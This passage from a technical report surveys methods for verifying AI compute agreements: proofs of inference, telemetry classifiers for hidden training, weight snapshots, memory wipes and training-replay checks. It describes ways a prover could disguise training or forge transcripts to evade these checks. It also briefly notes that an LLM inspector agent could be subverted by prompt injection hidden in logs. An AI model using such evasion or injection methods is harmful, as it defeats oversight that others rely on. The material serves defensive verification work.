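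Some steps in a model are hard to express as sums. For these, the parties fix a table of inputs and their correct outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. Systems that hide the weights also mask the numbers that the proof would otherwise reveal.

The prover has much more to do than the verifier because it must account for every intermediate number in the calculation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports about 600 billion of these numbers for a 32-billion-weight model reading 16,384 tokens. AI chips are also poorly suited to the work, because they are designed for fast, approximate arithmetic and proofs need exact whole numbers.

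### From 15 minutes to seconds

In 2024 a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues report that committing to the weights took another 986 seconds. They also repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days, but this assumes a separate proof for every token. According to Xia and colleagues, newer systems prove a whole answer at once.

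The verifier doesn't need a proof of every answer, because it can pick answers at random as in the previous section. At zkLLM's speed, 300 proofs a day would take

300 × 803 = 240,900 seconds

or about 2.8 days of one GPU's time. Three A100s could keep up. If the work grows in proportion to the number of weights, the 70-billion-weight example model would need about 15.

Systems published since then are much faster:

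| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | One A100 | 392 seconds |
| Attestable (company's figure) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 | 19 seconds |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 | 23 seconds |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active per token | One H100 | 9 seconds |

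The table compares different models and chips, so it gives only a rough idea of progress. Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Anthropic figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

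FlashProve reaches its speed by proving 24 requests together. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove a single request with a 1,024-token prompt. Even one at a time, 300 proofs would take about five hours on one H100, and batching would cut that to less than an hour. Each proof is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on a 24-thread processor. Before the first proof, the prover spends 39 minutes committing to the weights, and that commitment covers about 16 million requests.

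Proving still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary software needs to process the same text. That is far too much to prove every answer, but it is manageable for a sample. Even the 600,000 daily checks considered in the previous section would need only about 65 H100s at FlashProve's batch speed, which is very few for a large AI company.

According to Cankaya, proofs could replace the sealed audit room once they are good enough. The network taps would still record the hashes, and the prover would answer each challenge with a proof instead of sending its data to the room.

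### What a proof covers so far

The systems in the table prove exact calculations, but commercial services use arithmetic that rounds. FlashProve and Sable therefore convert the model to whole-number arithmetic and prove the converted version's calculations. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number model's top choice at each token, and no reply matched at every token. An honest company that served the ordinary version would therefore fail an exact check.

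It could pass by serving the whole-number version to its users, with some loss of quality. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same top token as the original 86.3% of the time. On two newer models, his versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school maths. Under an agreement, the whole-number version is another converted model, so it needs its own safety test and register entry. The parties should also make the proof system's commitment during the registration session, because a commitment that the prover makes alone later could be to any model.

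FlashProve can instead accept tokens that were not the model's top choice, within set limits. But this brings back the problem of tolerance, because a slightly altered model might also stay within the limits. Song (2026) claims in *FlashProve-Next* to have solved this problem by proving that each operation rounded within agreed bounds, so that a company could serve its model as usual. The claim comes from a single independent researcher and would need outside testing before anyone relied on it.

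FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens, while the average request in Cankaya's estimate has about 6,000. By default, each proof checks only one token of the answer, although FlashProve can check all of them at about the same speed. It works only for mixture-of-experts models, so it can't check the example model, which uses all its weights for every token.

Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens and models of both kinds. It proves 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, so if the time again grows with the number of weights, one GPU could make a little over 400 such proofs a day for a model with 70 billion weights. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. Sable is therefore suitable for openly released models, and FlashProve for secret ones.

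The software may also contain errors. Anthropic's team used a program called Lean to check the mathematics behind FlashProve, but the fast checking program meant for everyday use has no such guarantee. It agreed with a slower, Lean-based checker on every test proof.

Some proofs need less computation but provide less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes that the prover commit to all the intermediate numbers and reveal only those along a path through the model. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-weight model. However, the method relies on an assumption about how much two models differ in their internal behavior, and it reveals some of the weights.

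### The model on the next machine

Attestation and proofs can both show that a particular answer came from the registered model, but neither can rule out another model running elsewhere. A prover could even start a second protected machine on the same server, and it would not appear in the first machine's report.

The second machine would not need much computing power. Gloria Z considers a data centre whose owner hides 1% of its capacity. The data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second. The hidden capacity would take about 100 days to perform 10^24 operations, the limit above which MIRI's draft treaty prohibits training. It could complete the fine-tuning run from earlier in 42 seconds.

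## Checking that declared computers are not training

Re-computation, attestation and proofs all start from an answer that the prover's computers have given. Secret training need not produce any answers, so to rule it out the verifier has to find out what the chips do when they are not producing answers. It can do this only at declared sites, the data centres that the prover has reported and opened to checks.

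### What training does that inference does not

Inference sends data through the model's layers in one direction. Training adds a backward pass, which computes a gradient for each weight, or how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Robey (2025) notes in *Inference Benchmark Tutorial* that training uses more memory because the program must store the layers' intermediate results, or activations, until the backward pass has used them.

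Most training programs also keep an optimiser state, usually two running averages per weight computed from its recent gradients. When several copies of the model train in parallel, they exchange gradients before each update so that they stay identical. The program then writes new weights.

For full fine-tuning, a common recipe takes 16 bytes per weight:

- the weight itself: 2 bytes
- its gradient: 2 bytes
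- a more precise copy of the weight: 4 bytes
- the two running averages: 8 bytes

At 16 bytes per parameter, training the example model takes 16 × (70 × 10^9) bytes of memory, or 1,120 GB. That would fill fourteen H100s, which have 80 GB each, while two are enough to hold the 140 GB of weights for inference. Developers can reduce the training total by changing the training method, but it remains well above 140 GB.

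Adapter training does not change the main weights, so the computer does not need to store gradients or running averages for them. Only the 65.5 million numbers in the rank-16 adapter need the full 16 bytes each, about 1 GB in total.

| | Inference | Full fine-tuning | Adapter training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, gradients and optimiser state | 140 GB | 1,120 GB | 141 GB |
| Working memory | 42 GB (32 conversations of 4,000 tokens) | At least 5 GB (one text of 4,000 tokens) | At least 5 GB (one text of 4,000 tokens) |
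| Gradients exchanged per update | None | 140 GB | 131 MB |
| New weights to save | None | 140 GB | 131 MB |

The figures for working memory assume that the training program stores only each layer's input and recalculates the rest. Adapter training can then fit into less memory than the same chips use to serve 32 customers. Full fine-tuning needs about three times as many operations per token as inference, but adapter training needs only about twice as many, because the program can skip the gradients of the frozen weights.

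### Reading power, memory and network use

Nvidia's chips already report how busy they are, how much memory they are using and how much power they draw. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether nine such readings, taken once a second, reveal training. The readings include temperature, clock speeds and the traffic between the chip and its host computer, but nothing about the model or data.

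They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. The runs were training, inference, or unrelated jobs such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. From these they built a classifier in which 400 decision trees vote on whether a chip is training. Given 30 seconds of readings, it was right 98.2% of the time, and it wrongly flagged 3.1% of the stretches without training.

Rahman and Tajdari then took both sides in a contest. Over five rounds they designed 20 families of disguise for training, and after each round they retrained the classifier. It always detected a disguise that it had been trained on. The fairer test is how it did on a disguise that was new to it:

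| Type of disguise | Detected before training on any disguises | Detected after training on other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how hard the chip works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Saving memory or imitating other jobs | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Mixing training into inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combining several disguises | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading the training over several GPUs | 72–100% | 100% |
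| Exploiting knowledge of the classifier's workings | Not tested | 43–87% |

Adapter training designed with full knowledge of an earlier classifier was the only disguise that escaped detection more than half the time, which is consistent with the memory arithmetic. A verifier should therefore keep its current classifier secret and retrain it often, as spam filter operators do.

The multi-GPU result is encouraging because the example model needs at least two chips. Rahman and Tajdari attribute it to the regular exchange of data during training, which is hard to hide on every chip at once. However, they tested only four ways of disguising multi-GPU training, and none used knowledge of the classifier.

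They also argue that measuring energy use helps the verifier in the long run, since training on a given number of tokens takes three times as much energy as reading them. But a prover that trains on a third as many tokens uses about the same energy as honest inference, so the verifier needs a record of how many tokens the chips processed as well as a power meter.

Baker and colleagues propose combining these methods in what they call compute accounting. The prover declares its jobs, and the verifier repeats a sample of them and uses power meters to check whether the declared jobs account for all the work done at the site. This should reveal a large hidden job but will not reveal a tiny one, because the total is uncertain. Even Lucid Computing's testbed is only meant to get within 10% of the true total.

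These checks work only if the prover cannot forge the readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even an H100 has no sealed log, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset, suppress or fake its counters. Rahman and Tajdari accept this, and their results hold only if the chip protects the readings, signs them before sending them, and prevents anyone from replacing the monitoring program. A proposed follow-up project, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* (Manifund), would build physical sensors instead. Under an agreement between rivals, sensors that the verifier has installed and guards are probably the better choice.

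A language model can also do the classifying. Hausenloy and Li built an inspector agent for the Verifier Challenge project. The agent is a version of Claude with added software, and it reads a record of power, memory, clock speeds and temperature. According to Cankaya, it gives a verdict, a level of confidence and the signals behind the verdict, and in a demonstration it classified both the type of work and the size of the model. The listed signals would help a human investigator, who learns little from the votes of 400 decision trees. Cankaya gives no accuracy figures and warns that such agents must resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material that the agent reads. Such instructions would be much easier to hide in a prover's logs than in a list of temperatures.

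### Random snapshots of the weights

Instead of inferring what a chip is doing, the verifier could look at what is in its memory. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips keep a log for this purpose:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software freezes the chip briefly and copies the part of the model in its memory to the prover's storage.
2. It hashes the copy and keeps the hash where only the built-in software can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
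3. Inspectors later pick chips at random. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For every hash, the prover has to account for the weights behind it with a training transcript, the record of data, code, settings and intermediate weights from which the run can be checked.

The timing must be random because a prover who knew it could swap in compliant weights just beforehand. Step 4 is simpler under a freeze because every snapshot should match part of a registered model.

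Shavit designed the scheme for very large training runs, which it can catch with surprisingly few inspections. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within a month of its end, inspectors would have to examine 771 chips a year. A run the size of GPT-3's training, about 3 × 10^23 operations, occupies far fewer chips, so catching it would take about 24,300 inspections a year.

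The example fine-tuning run occupies a chip for three hours, or an eighth of a day. At a tenth of a snapshot per day, the expected number of snapshots during the run is

0.1 × 0.125 = 0.0125

The chance that any snapshot of the run exists is about 1%, even if inspectors examine every chip. Shavit says the framework does not cover fine-tuning or other small-scale training.

Taking snapshots more often would help against full fine-tuning, but adapter training leaves the main weights exactly as registered, so a snapshot of them would match. The log has to include the adapter too, and different programs put it in different places. Shavit suggests recording which memory regions the prover says hold the weights, along with a copy of the running code, so that an analyst can check the claim later. A simpler rule for a freeze would be to snapshot the whole memory and require the prover to explain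 all of it.

The scheme also depends on built-in software that the prover cannot replace. Shavit expects a state with unlimited access to a chip to defeat its electronic protections, but thinks that doing so would usually leave physical damage that an inspector could find. Many chips already sold lack the necessary features. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, so he would exempt some of them until someone can reliably tell training from other jobs. A prover could easily hide three hours of fine-tuning on the exempt chips.

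### Leaving no room in memory

Another approach is to leave no memory free for training. The verifier fills the spare memory with random data, which nobody can compress, and asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. The prover cannot answer if it has deleted the data to make room for something else, and it answers late if it has moved the data elsewhere.

Two servers with eight H100s each have 1,280 GB of GPU memory in total, just enough for full fine-tuning of the example model. If the verifier required 200 GB of that memory to hold random data, full fine-tuning would no longer fit. But adapter training needs only about 146 GB, including the weights. To prevent it, the verifier would have to fill the memory that the service needs for its customers' conversations. Memory challenges can therefore make full fine-tuning difficult on machines that serve customers, but they cannot prevent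 adapter training without shutting down the service.

Timing the replies is also difficult. According to Cankaya, a computer takes about 100 nanoseconds to read its own main memory and one to two microseconds to fetch data from another server. A fast solid-state disk takes a few microseconds. The timing device must be close to the memory, or network delays will obscure the difference. As far as Cankaya knows, no one has yet shown that a device on the network can distinguish one server's memory from that of a neighbouring server.

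Monfared and colleagues are developing a version for GPUs that requires no trusted hardware in the prover's machine. The verifier places a large block of random data in the GPU's memory and later sends fresh random numbers. The GPU has to combine these numbers with the block in a calculation that reads parts of the block in an unpredictable order. The calculation is fast only if the block is still in the GPU's own memory.

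They also timed puzzles that keep the processor busy. On an Nvidia T4, an older and smaller chip, a puzzle took an average of 19 seconds with nothing else running, 33 seconds alongside a small language model and 52 seconds alongside a larger one. Such a delay could reveal that a chip the prover declared idle is in use, but not whether the other job is training or inference. Solving times vary so much by chance that the verifier needs many puzzles, each of which uses computing time. Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as indicators, not proof.

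Related methods have worked on a smaller scale or with help from a host computer. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) reports a timed check of a small ARM computer that makes 500 passes over 192 KB of memory in about nine seconds. An H100 has about 400,000 times as much memory. In *SAGE* (2023), Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues describe a software check that they consider practical for GPUs today. It establishes which code is running, but according to Cankaya it relies on a protected program in the host computer to time the GPU, which again requires trusting a chip maker.

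### Wiping the machines

If training has to share its memory with honest work, the verifier can still interrupt it with a full memory wipe. Training builds up its result over many updates, and the wipe destroys whatever the prover has not already sent out. However, it is difficult to prove that the wipe was complete.

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, reports Amodo's first experiments on this. The verifier sends a short random seed, from which the prover's machine calculates enough data to fill its memory. The data consists of labels, each a hash of its own position and several earlier labels:

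*L*(*n*) = *H*(*n*, *L*(*p*_1), …, *L*(*p*_k))

Here *H* is the hash function and *p*_1 to *p*_k are the positions of the earlier labels. The verifier then asks for labels at random positions and allows very little time for each reply. A prover that kept something else in memory would have to recalculate the missing label and the earlier labels it depends on.

The scheme is secure if rebuilding a label takes longer than the time limit. Amodo allowed one millisecond, in which its test server's main processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes. It therefore used only labels that would take at least 65,536 hashes to rebuild. The machine still has to calculate the easier labels along the way, which makes the wipe slow. In a simple version, filling 130 GiB would have taken about 61 hours. Dividing the memory into many small sections greatly reduced that time.

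Amodo ran a complete wipe only on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, where it erased more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of main memory. It estimates that wiping a server with Nvidia's GB200 chips would take 43 minutes, excluding disks, based on speeds it measured on an H200 and an ordinary processor. A 1 TB drive advertised at 4,000 MB a second averaged only about 160, so wiping a server with 15 TB of storage could take over 24 hours. If the verifier ordered a wipe every week, the server would lose 0.4% of its time if it had no disks and about 14% if it had 15 TB of them. A site that wants frequent wipes should probably keep its disks elsewhere.

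All the connected machines must also hold the random data at the same time, or the prover could move its secrets from one to another. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

A wipe can never cover all of a machine's memory, because the machine needs a minimal operating system to perform it. Amodo expects the unwiped memory to be less than 1 GiB per system. That is far less than the 1,120 GB needed for full fine-tuning, but it could hold up to eight copies of the 131 MB adapter. Like the other memory checks, wiping therefore works well against full fine-tuning but poorly against adapters.

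### Limiting the data links

Large training runs depend on fast connections between chips, so the parties could also cap the speed of the links between groups of servers. At one gigabit a second, exchanging 140 GB of gradients would take about 19 minutes per update, making a run with thousands of updates impractical. Shavit suggests similar limits on the connections of chips exempt from his snapshots, though inspectors would need a way to confirm how the prover had wired them.

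An adapter's gradients would cross the same link in about one second, but they don't have to cross it at all, because a single server can train the adapter. Only the training data has to enter the server, and 10 million tokens take up only about 21 MB, which could be disguised as customers' requests.

Getting the adapter out is harder if network taps record all outgoing traffic and the prover has to explain it. Secretly leaking the 131 MB at one kilobit a second would take 12 days, so a weekly wipe could interrupt the transfer. But a weekly wipe would not stop the smallest adapters, such as the one described earlier with 13 trained numbers, which would leak in a fraction of a second.

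The parties also have to let a company move data between its own sites. In a comment on *a system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the forum version of Cankaya's draft, a reader proposes that every hash recorded when data leaves one monitored site should match a hash recorded when it arrives at another. Legitimate transfers could then continue, and data sent to an unmonitored computer would have a departure hash but no matching arrival hash.

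### Why reinforcement learning is the hard case

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own scored attempts at a task. Generating these attempts is ordinary inference. It computes no gradients, and its power and memory readings look like those from computers serving a busy chatbot.

Writing also takes up most of the time. Learning from a token requires about three times as many operations as writing it, but chips write slowly because each token depends on the one before. Suppose a chip reaches 5% of its top speed when writing and 40% when learning. Writing a token then takes 2 / 0.05 = 40 units of time and learning from it takes 6 / 0.4 = 15, so the chip spends 73% of its time writing. If the developer uses only a quarter of the attempts for learning, the share rises to 91%.

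Developers can also put the two jobs on separate machines. The machines that do the writing then never train, so a classifier would be correct to label them all "inference". The closest evidence is from tests in which Rahman and Tajdari diluted training with up to 20 times as much inference. Their classifier, which had been trained on other disguises, caught 87–100% of these runs, but it could do so because the same chip was doing both jobs.

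Replaying the recorded answers helps here because, after the first update, the machines writing them run a changed model, whose output no longer matches the registered model's. A prover could avoid this mismatch by writing all the attempts with the registered model and making the update afterwards. The records of the writing would then be genuine, and the prover would only have to hide a short burst of training.

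The verifier could search the records for many attempts at the same task followed by automatic scoring. But honest developers produce the same pattern when they test a model, and so do services that generate several answers and show the customer the best one. Requiring developers to declare large batches of scored attempts would at least give the verifier something definite to check.

### Three GPU-hours in seven million

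Suppose that the verifier gives up on continuous monitoring and picks random moments on random chips. For each, the prover must show what the chip was doing, and the verifier checks the explanation. A site with 10,000 GPUs has

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million GPU-hours

in a month. The fine-tuning run takes three of these, or about 4 parts in 10 million. By the sampling rule for recorded answers, a 95% chance of catching it requires about 7.2 million checks, which is one per chip per hour.

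If each check replays one average request, about six H100s could keep up. False alarms are again the bigger obstacle. On average, three of the 7.2 million checks would land on the fine-tuning run, while a classifier that wrongly flagged 3.1% of innocent moments would raise over 220,000 false alarms. At one false alarm per 100,000 checks, there would be 72 to investigate each month, which a determined verifier could perhaps manage.

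The altered model is much easier to catch once the prover serves it to many people, because that takes far more computing than the fine-tuning did. To catch it, the verifier needs a check that shows which model the chip was running, such as exact replay.

| Hidden activity in one month | GPU-hours | Share of the site's time | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuning run | 3 | 0.00004% | 7.2 million |
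| Altered model on one eight-GPU server for four hours | 32 | 0.0004% | 670,000 |
| Altered model on one eight-GPU server all month | 5,760 | 0.08% | 3,700 |
| Altered model on 100 GPUs all month | 72,000 | 1% | 300 |
| Altered model on 1,000 GPUs all month | 720,000 | 10% | 29 |

A company that secretly replaced its chatbot with an altered version would therefore fail one of the first few dozen checks. The same checks would probably stop a government from running a forbidden model for thousands of officials on declared computers. They do not apply if the prover moves the adapter to an undeclared computer.

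These checks are also of little use when the prover needs the altered model only briefly. Four hours on one server might be enough to find a way into a rival's network, and the verifier would need hundreds of thousands of checks to have a good chance of detecting this use.

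## Checking that a permitted update followed the rules

When an agreement permits some updates, the developer trains openly, and the verifier has to establish what the training did. Suppose the agreement has a process rule of the kind described earlier, which requires the developer to start from a registered version, use only approved data, run agreed code and stay within a compute limit. When the developer presents new weights, it has to show that this process alone turned the old weights into the new ones.

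The main evidence is the training transcript, which the verifier can replay in whole or in part. In principle, the developer could instead prove mathematically that the run was correct and keep the transcript to itself.

### Recording a run so that others can repeat it

Each training step works on one batch of text. A step should always produce the same result from the same starting weights, batch, code, settings and random numbers, so anyone who has a record of these can repeat it.

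*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking scientists' training runs, divides a run into segments of several steps each. Adapted to an agreement, the procedure could go like this:

1. Before training, the prover commits to the starting weights, the data and the code.
2. For each segment, it records a checkpoint at the start, the batches used and the weights at the end. The checkpoint includes the optimiser state, because the next step depends on it.
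3. It hashes these records into a Merkle tree and gives the verifier the root.
4. Only then does a random number decide which segments the verifier will replay. *SciCheck* suggests taking it from a source such as the next block of a public blockchain, which nobody can know in advance.
5. The prover supplies the records of the chosen segments, and the verifier checks them against the root.
6. The verifier runs those steps again and compares the result with the recorded end weights.

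Step 3 must come before step 4, because a prover who knew which segments the verifier would choose could do those honestly and invent the rest.

The verifier also compares hashes to confirm that the first checkpoint is the registered model, that each segment starts where the previous one ended, and that the final weights are the ones the developer wants to register. Replaying a segment exposes weights and data, so rivals would have to do it somewhere like the sealed audit room described earlier.

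### How many segments to replay

Suppose that the example fine-tuning run takes 1,000 steps of 10,000 tokens each, with a checkpoint every 10 steps. That makes 100 segments, and replaying one takes

6 × (70 × 10^9) × 100,000 = 4.2 × 10^16 operations

or about 105 seconds of one H100's work.

If *m* of the 100 segments are false and the verifier replays *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

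1 − *C*(100 − *m*, *k*) / *C*(100, *k*)

where *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For a single false segment this comes to *k*/100.

| False segments out of 100 | Segments to replay for a 95% chance of detection | H100 time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 2.8 hours |
| 2 | 78 | 2.3 hours |
| 5 | 45 | 1.3 hours |
| 10 | 25 | 44 minutes |
| 50 | 5 | 9 minutes |

If one segment in a hundred of a training record is false, it can conceal any amount of forbidden training, because the weights at its end need not have come from the weights at its start. The other 99 segments would still replay perfectly. By contrast, when a verifier samples a chatbot's recorded answers, one false answer in a hundred usually does limited harm.

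For an update this small, the verifier should therefore replay everything. That takes about three GPU-hours, as much as the original run, and costs about $6 at a rental price of $2 an hour. Replaying the whole run from the registered weights also saves storage, because the verifier needs only the checkpoints' hashes, to find where a mismatch began. For full fine-tuning, each checkpoint takes up about 12 bytes per weight (a precise copy of the weight and the two running averages), or 840 GB, so 100 of them would take up 84 TB. With the rank-16 adapter, 100 full checkpoints would take up only about 79 GB.

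Larger updates are harder to check. An update at the 10^23-operation ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty would take about 69,000 H100-hours, and replaying it in full would cost about another $140,000. A government could easily afford that, but a company that updates its model every week might object. The prover would also have to store more data. *SciCheck* limits this storage by drawing segments at the end of each epoch (a full pass through the data), so the prover can then delete the rest.

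### Proof-of-Learning and its failures

Much of this procedure comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which proposed a way for a developer to prove that it had trained a model, for instance if someone else claimed to own it. The developer logs the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings, the batches used and hashes of the data.

Once per epoch, their verifier ranks the segments by how far the weights moved and replays those with the largest changes, rather than choosing segments at random. Honest training usually moves the weights a little at a time, so a forger who jumps from one set of weights to another should leave an unusually large change. This partly solves the problem of the single false segment, but the experiments with 13 trained numbers showed that a small change can matter too.

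Different chips give slightly different results, so the verifier has to accept a replay that ends near the recorded weights. Jia and colleagues set a tolerance for this distance. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) attacked the scheme within five months, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) attacked it again a year later. The second paper explains that the tolerance has to be larger than the ordinary error in repeating a run but far smaller than the distance between two separately trained models.

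Even a tolerance in that range leaves room for forgery. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the test reduces all the weights to a single distance, so several different checkpoints may pass. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) discusses forgeries that replace some training examples with others while keeping the updates almost identical. This is worse for a rule about data, because a transcript could pass its replay and still list the wrong data.

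A cheat can also use any allowance made for honest error. A predictable rule for choosing which segments to check makes this worse, because the cheat knows which ones need to look right. Reuel and colleagues list scaling up Proof-of-Learning and making it robust to attack as open problems.

The original scheme was also designed to stop a different kind of cheat. Jia and colleagues count a forgery as a success only if it takes fewer resources than honest training, which makes sense when the forger wants credit for somebody else's model. But a government hiding an update that an agreement forbids might be willing to spend ten times the resources of honest training on a convincing transcript. So even if nobody had broken the scheme, its guarantee would not have covered that kind of forgery.

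### Testing whether the model remembers its data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to verify the training data without repeating the training. According to the summary in *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), their method relies on the fact that a model briefly memorises the examples it has just seen. The verifier can therefore test each checkpoint for signs of the data listed just before it in the training transcript. If the transcript lists a batch between steps 400 and 410, the checkpoint at step 410 should predict the text in that batch unusually well.

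This takes much less compute than replay because the verifier only has to run the model. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that the method also withstands several known attacks on Proof-of-Learning, but that it covers only supervised learning and that models may not always memorise in this way.

A more important limitation for an agreement is that finding traces of all the declared data does not show that the developer used nothing else. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) compared this kind of test with their own system and found that the test could not reliably detect added data. Rules that restrict training data are mainly meant to prevent such additions, so the memory test can support a replay but not replace it.

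### Why replayed training drifts

The verifier could avoid the tolerance problem by requiring a replay to match bit for bit. Rounding again makes this hard, since it depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers. The problem is worse in training than in inference because each step starts from the weights the last step produced, so the differences build up.

Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of Nvidia chip with the same software, data order and random numbers. Repeating a run on the same type of chip gave identical weights, but switching to another type gave different ones.

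Their solution is to calculate with 64-bit numbers and round each layer's results to 32 bits. This removes most discrepancies, since they begin in the last few digits. It fails when a result lies almost exactly halfway between two rounded values. If the chips were rounding to whole numbers, for example, one might calculate 2.4999 and round down to 2, while another calculated 2.5001 and rounded up to 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

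With this log, the auditor's weights exactly matched the trainer's for every pair of chips. Srivastava and colleagues tested the log on GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, and on an image classifier with 23 million. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 numbers per step. For GPT-2, the log took about 20 MB per step, so an update of 1,000 steps would need 20 GB. Saving the weights at every step, as a strict version of Proof-of-Learning would require, would take 2.78 GB per step.

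A dishonest trainer could falsify the log to steer the result, but the auditor follows the log only when the auditor's own result is close to the midpoint, which leaves the trainer few choices. Srivastava and colleagues argue that these are too few to plant a back door of the trainer's choosing, though they leave a full analysis to future work.

Arun and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Gensyn, developed RepOps, software that addresses the source of the problem by making every chip add in the same order. It needs no rounding log, but the chip can do less of its work in parallel.

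A verifier with the same type of chip as the prover can use a less demanding method. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports the smallest slowdowns, achieved just by choosing software settings that fix the order of addition. The slowdown grew with the length of the training texts, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192.

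| Method | Language models tested | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings, same type of chip (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | 7 billion weights, on eight H100s | 1.6–8.2% |
| Rounding log, different chips (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million weights | 20–40% for the trainer, 30–70% for the auditor |
| RepOps, different chips (Arun and colleagues) | 1 billion weights, full training on an A100 | 67% |
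| RepOps, different chips (Arun and colleagues) | 8 billion weights, adapter training on an A100 | 126% |

RepOps slowed training much more on weaker hardware. On an Nvidia T4, the 1-billion-weight model took 374% longer to train. RepOps also works only on single chips and with 32-bit numbers, and Srivastava and colleagues leave multi-chip training to future work. The example model does not fit on one chip, so for now its verifier would need the same equipment as the prover.

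Some ways of dividing a model among chips still cause problems. In tensor parallelism, for example, several chips share the work of each layer and constantly exchange results to combine them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that making these exchanges exactly repeatable within a server cut their speed by 64–89%. They hope to avoid most of this slowdown with custom software.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

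If the verifier replays the whole update and gets different weights, the prover can claim that the verifier's computer made an error or that the verifier is lying. Asking a neutral party to repeat the run would help only if that party had a suitable data centre and both sides trusted it with the model.

Verde, the dispute procedure of Arun and colleagues, lets a referee with very little computing power decide. If two calculations start from the same numbers and end with different ones, there must be a first operation where they part. The procedure finds it as follows:

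1. Both sides hand over the hashes of their checkpoints. In the example update, these might agree up to step 400 and differ at step 410.
2. Both sides repeat those ten steps and hash the result of each one. Now they agree up to step 406 and differ at step 407.
3. Each side lists every operation in step 407 in a fixed order, including the backward pass and the optimiser's update. The list includes a hash of each operation's inputs and outputs.
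4. The referee checks that each list matches the hash that the same side gave for step 407, so neither can change its story. It then finds the first entry where the lists differ.

What the referee does next depends on the difference:

- If the two sides name different operations, the referee compares them with the agreed program.
- If they name different inputs, it traces the input to its source. Should this be the starting checkpoint, only the honest side can produce a Merkle path to it. Otherwise the input came from an earlier operation, whose output both sides have already accepted.
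- If only the outputs differ, the referee carries out that single operation itself.

The referee does about a hundredth of the work needed to run the model, and even the largest operations can be split into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory. If each round compares 20 checkpoints, the two sides rerun less than 6% of the training in total. Narrowing in rounds also avoids hashing every step of the original run, which would be slow for a large model. Hashing the weights and optimiser state of a model with 8 billion weights took about 15 seconds on an Apple laptop chip.

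Arun and colleagues designed Verde for customers who hire several computing firms and trust none of them. The customer gets the right result as long as at least one firm is honest. Under an agreement, the prover's and verifier's computers would take the place of the firms, and the procedure would protect an honest prover from a false accusation. It could also keep more of the model secret, because the referee needs the numbers for only one operation to settle a dispute. All this assumes that the computation can be repeated exactly. Otherwise, the first difference the referee found would probably be a harmless rounding error.

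### Checking steps while the training runs

Liu and Sharma build the checks into the training run. At every step, their software records hashes of the batch and the optimiser state, along with a "sketch" of the weights. To make the sketch, it multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of random vectors and hashes the much smaller result. The sketch after one step has to match the sketch before the next, which makes it hard to swap the weights between steps. The software also repeats about 1% of the steps to check them against the record.

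On a model with 2.02 billion weights spread over two GPUs, this slowed training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory. In experiments where undeclared data was spread evenly through the run, the system detected it almost every time once the amount reached what earlier research had found was enough for an effective attack. This result depends heavily on the even spread, because if only one of 1,000 steps is false, repeating 1% of the steps gives about a 1% chance of catching it.

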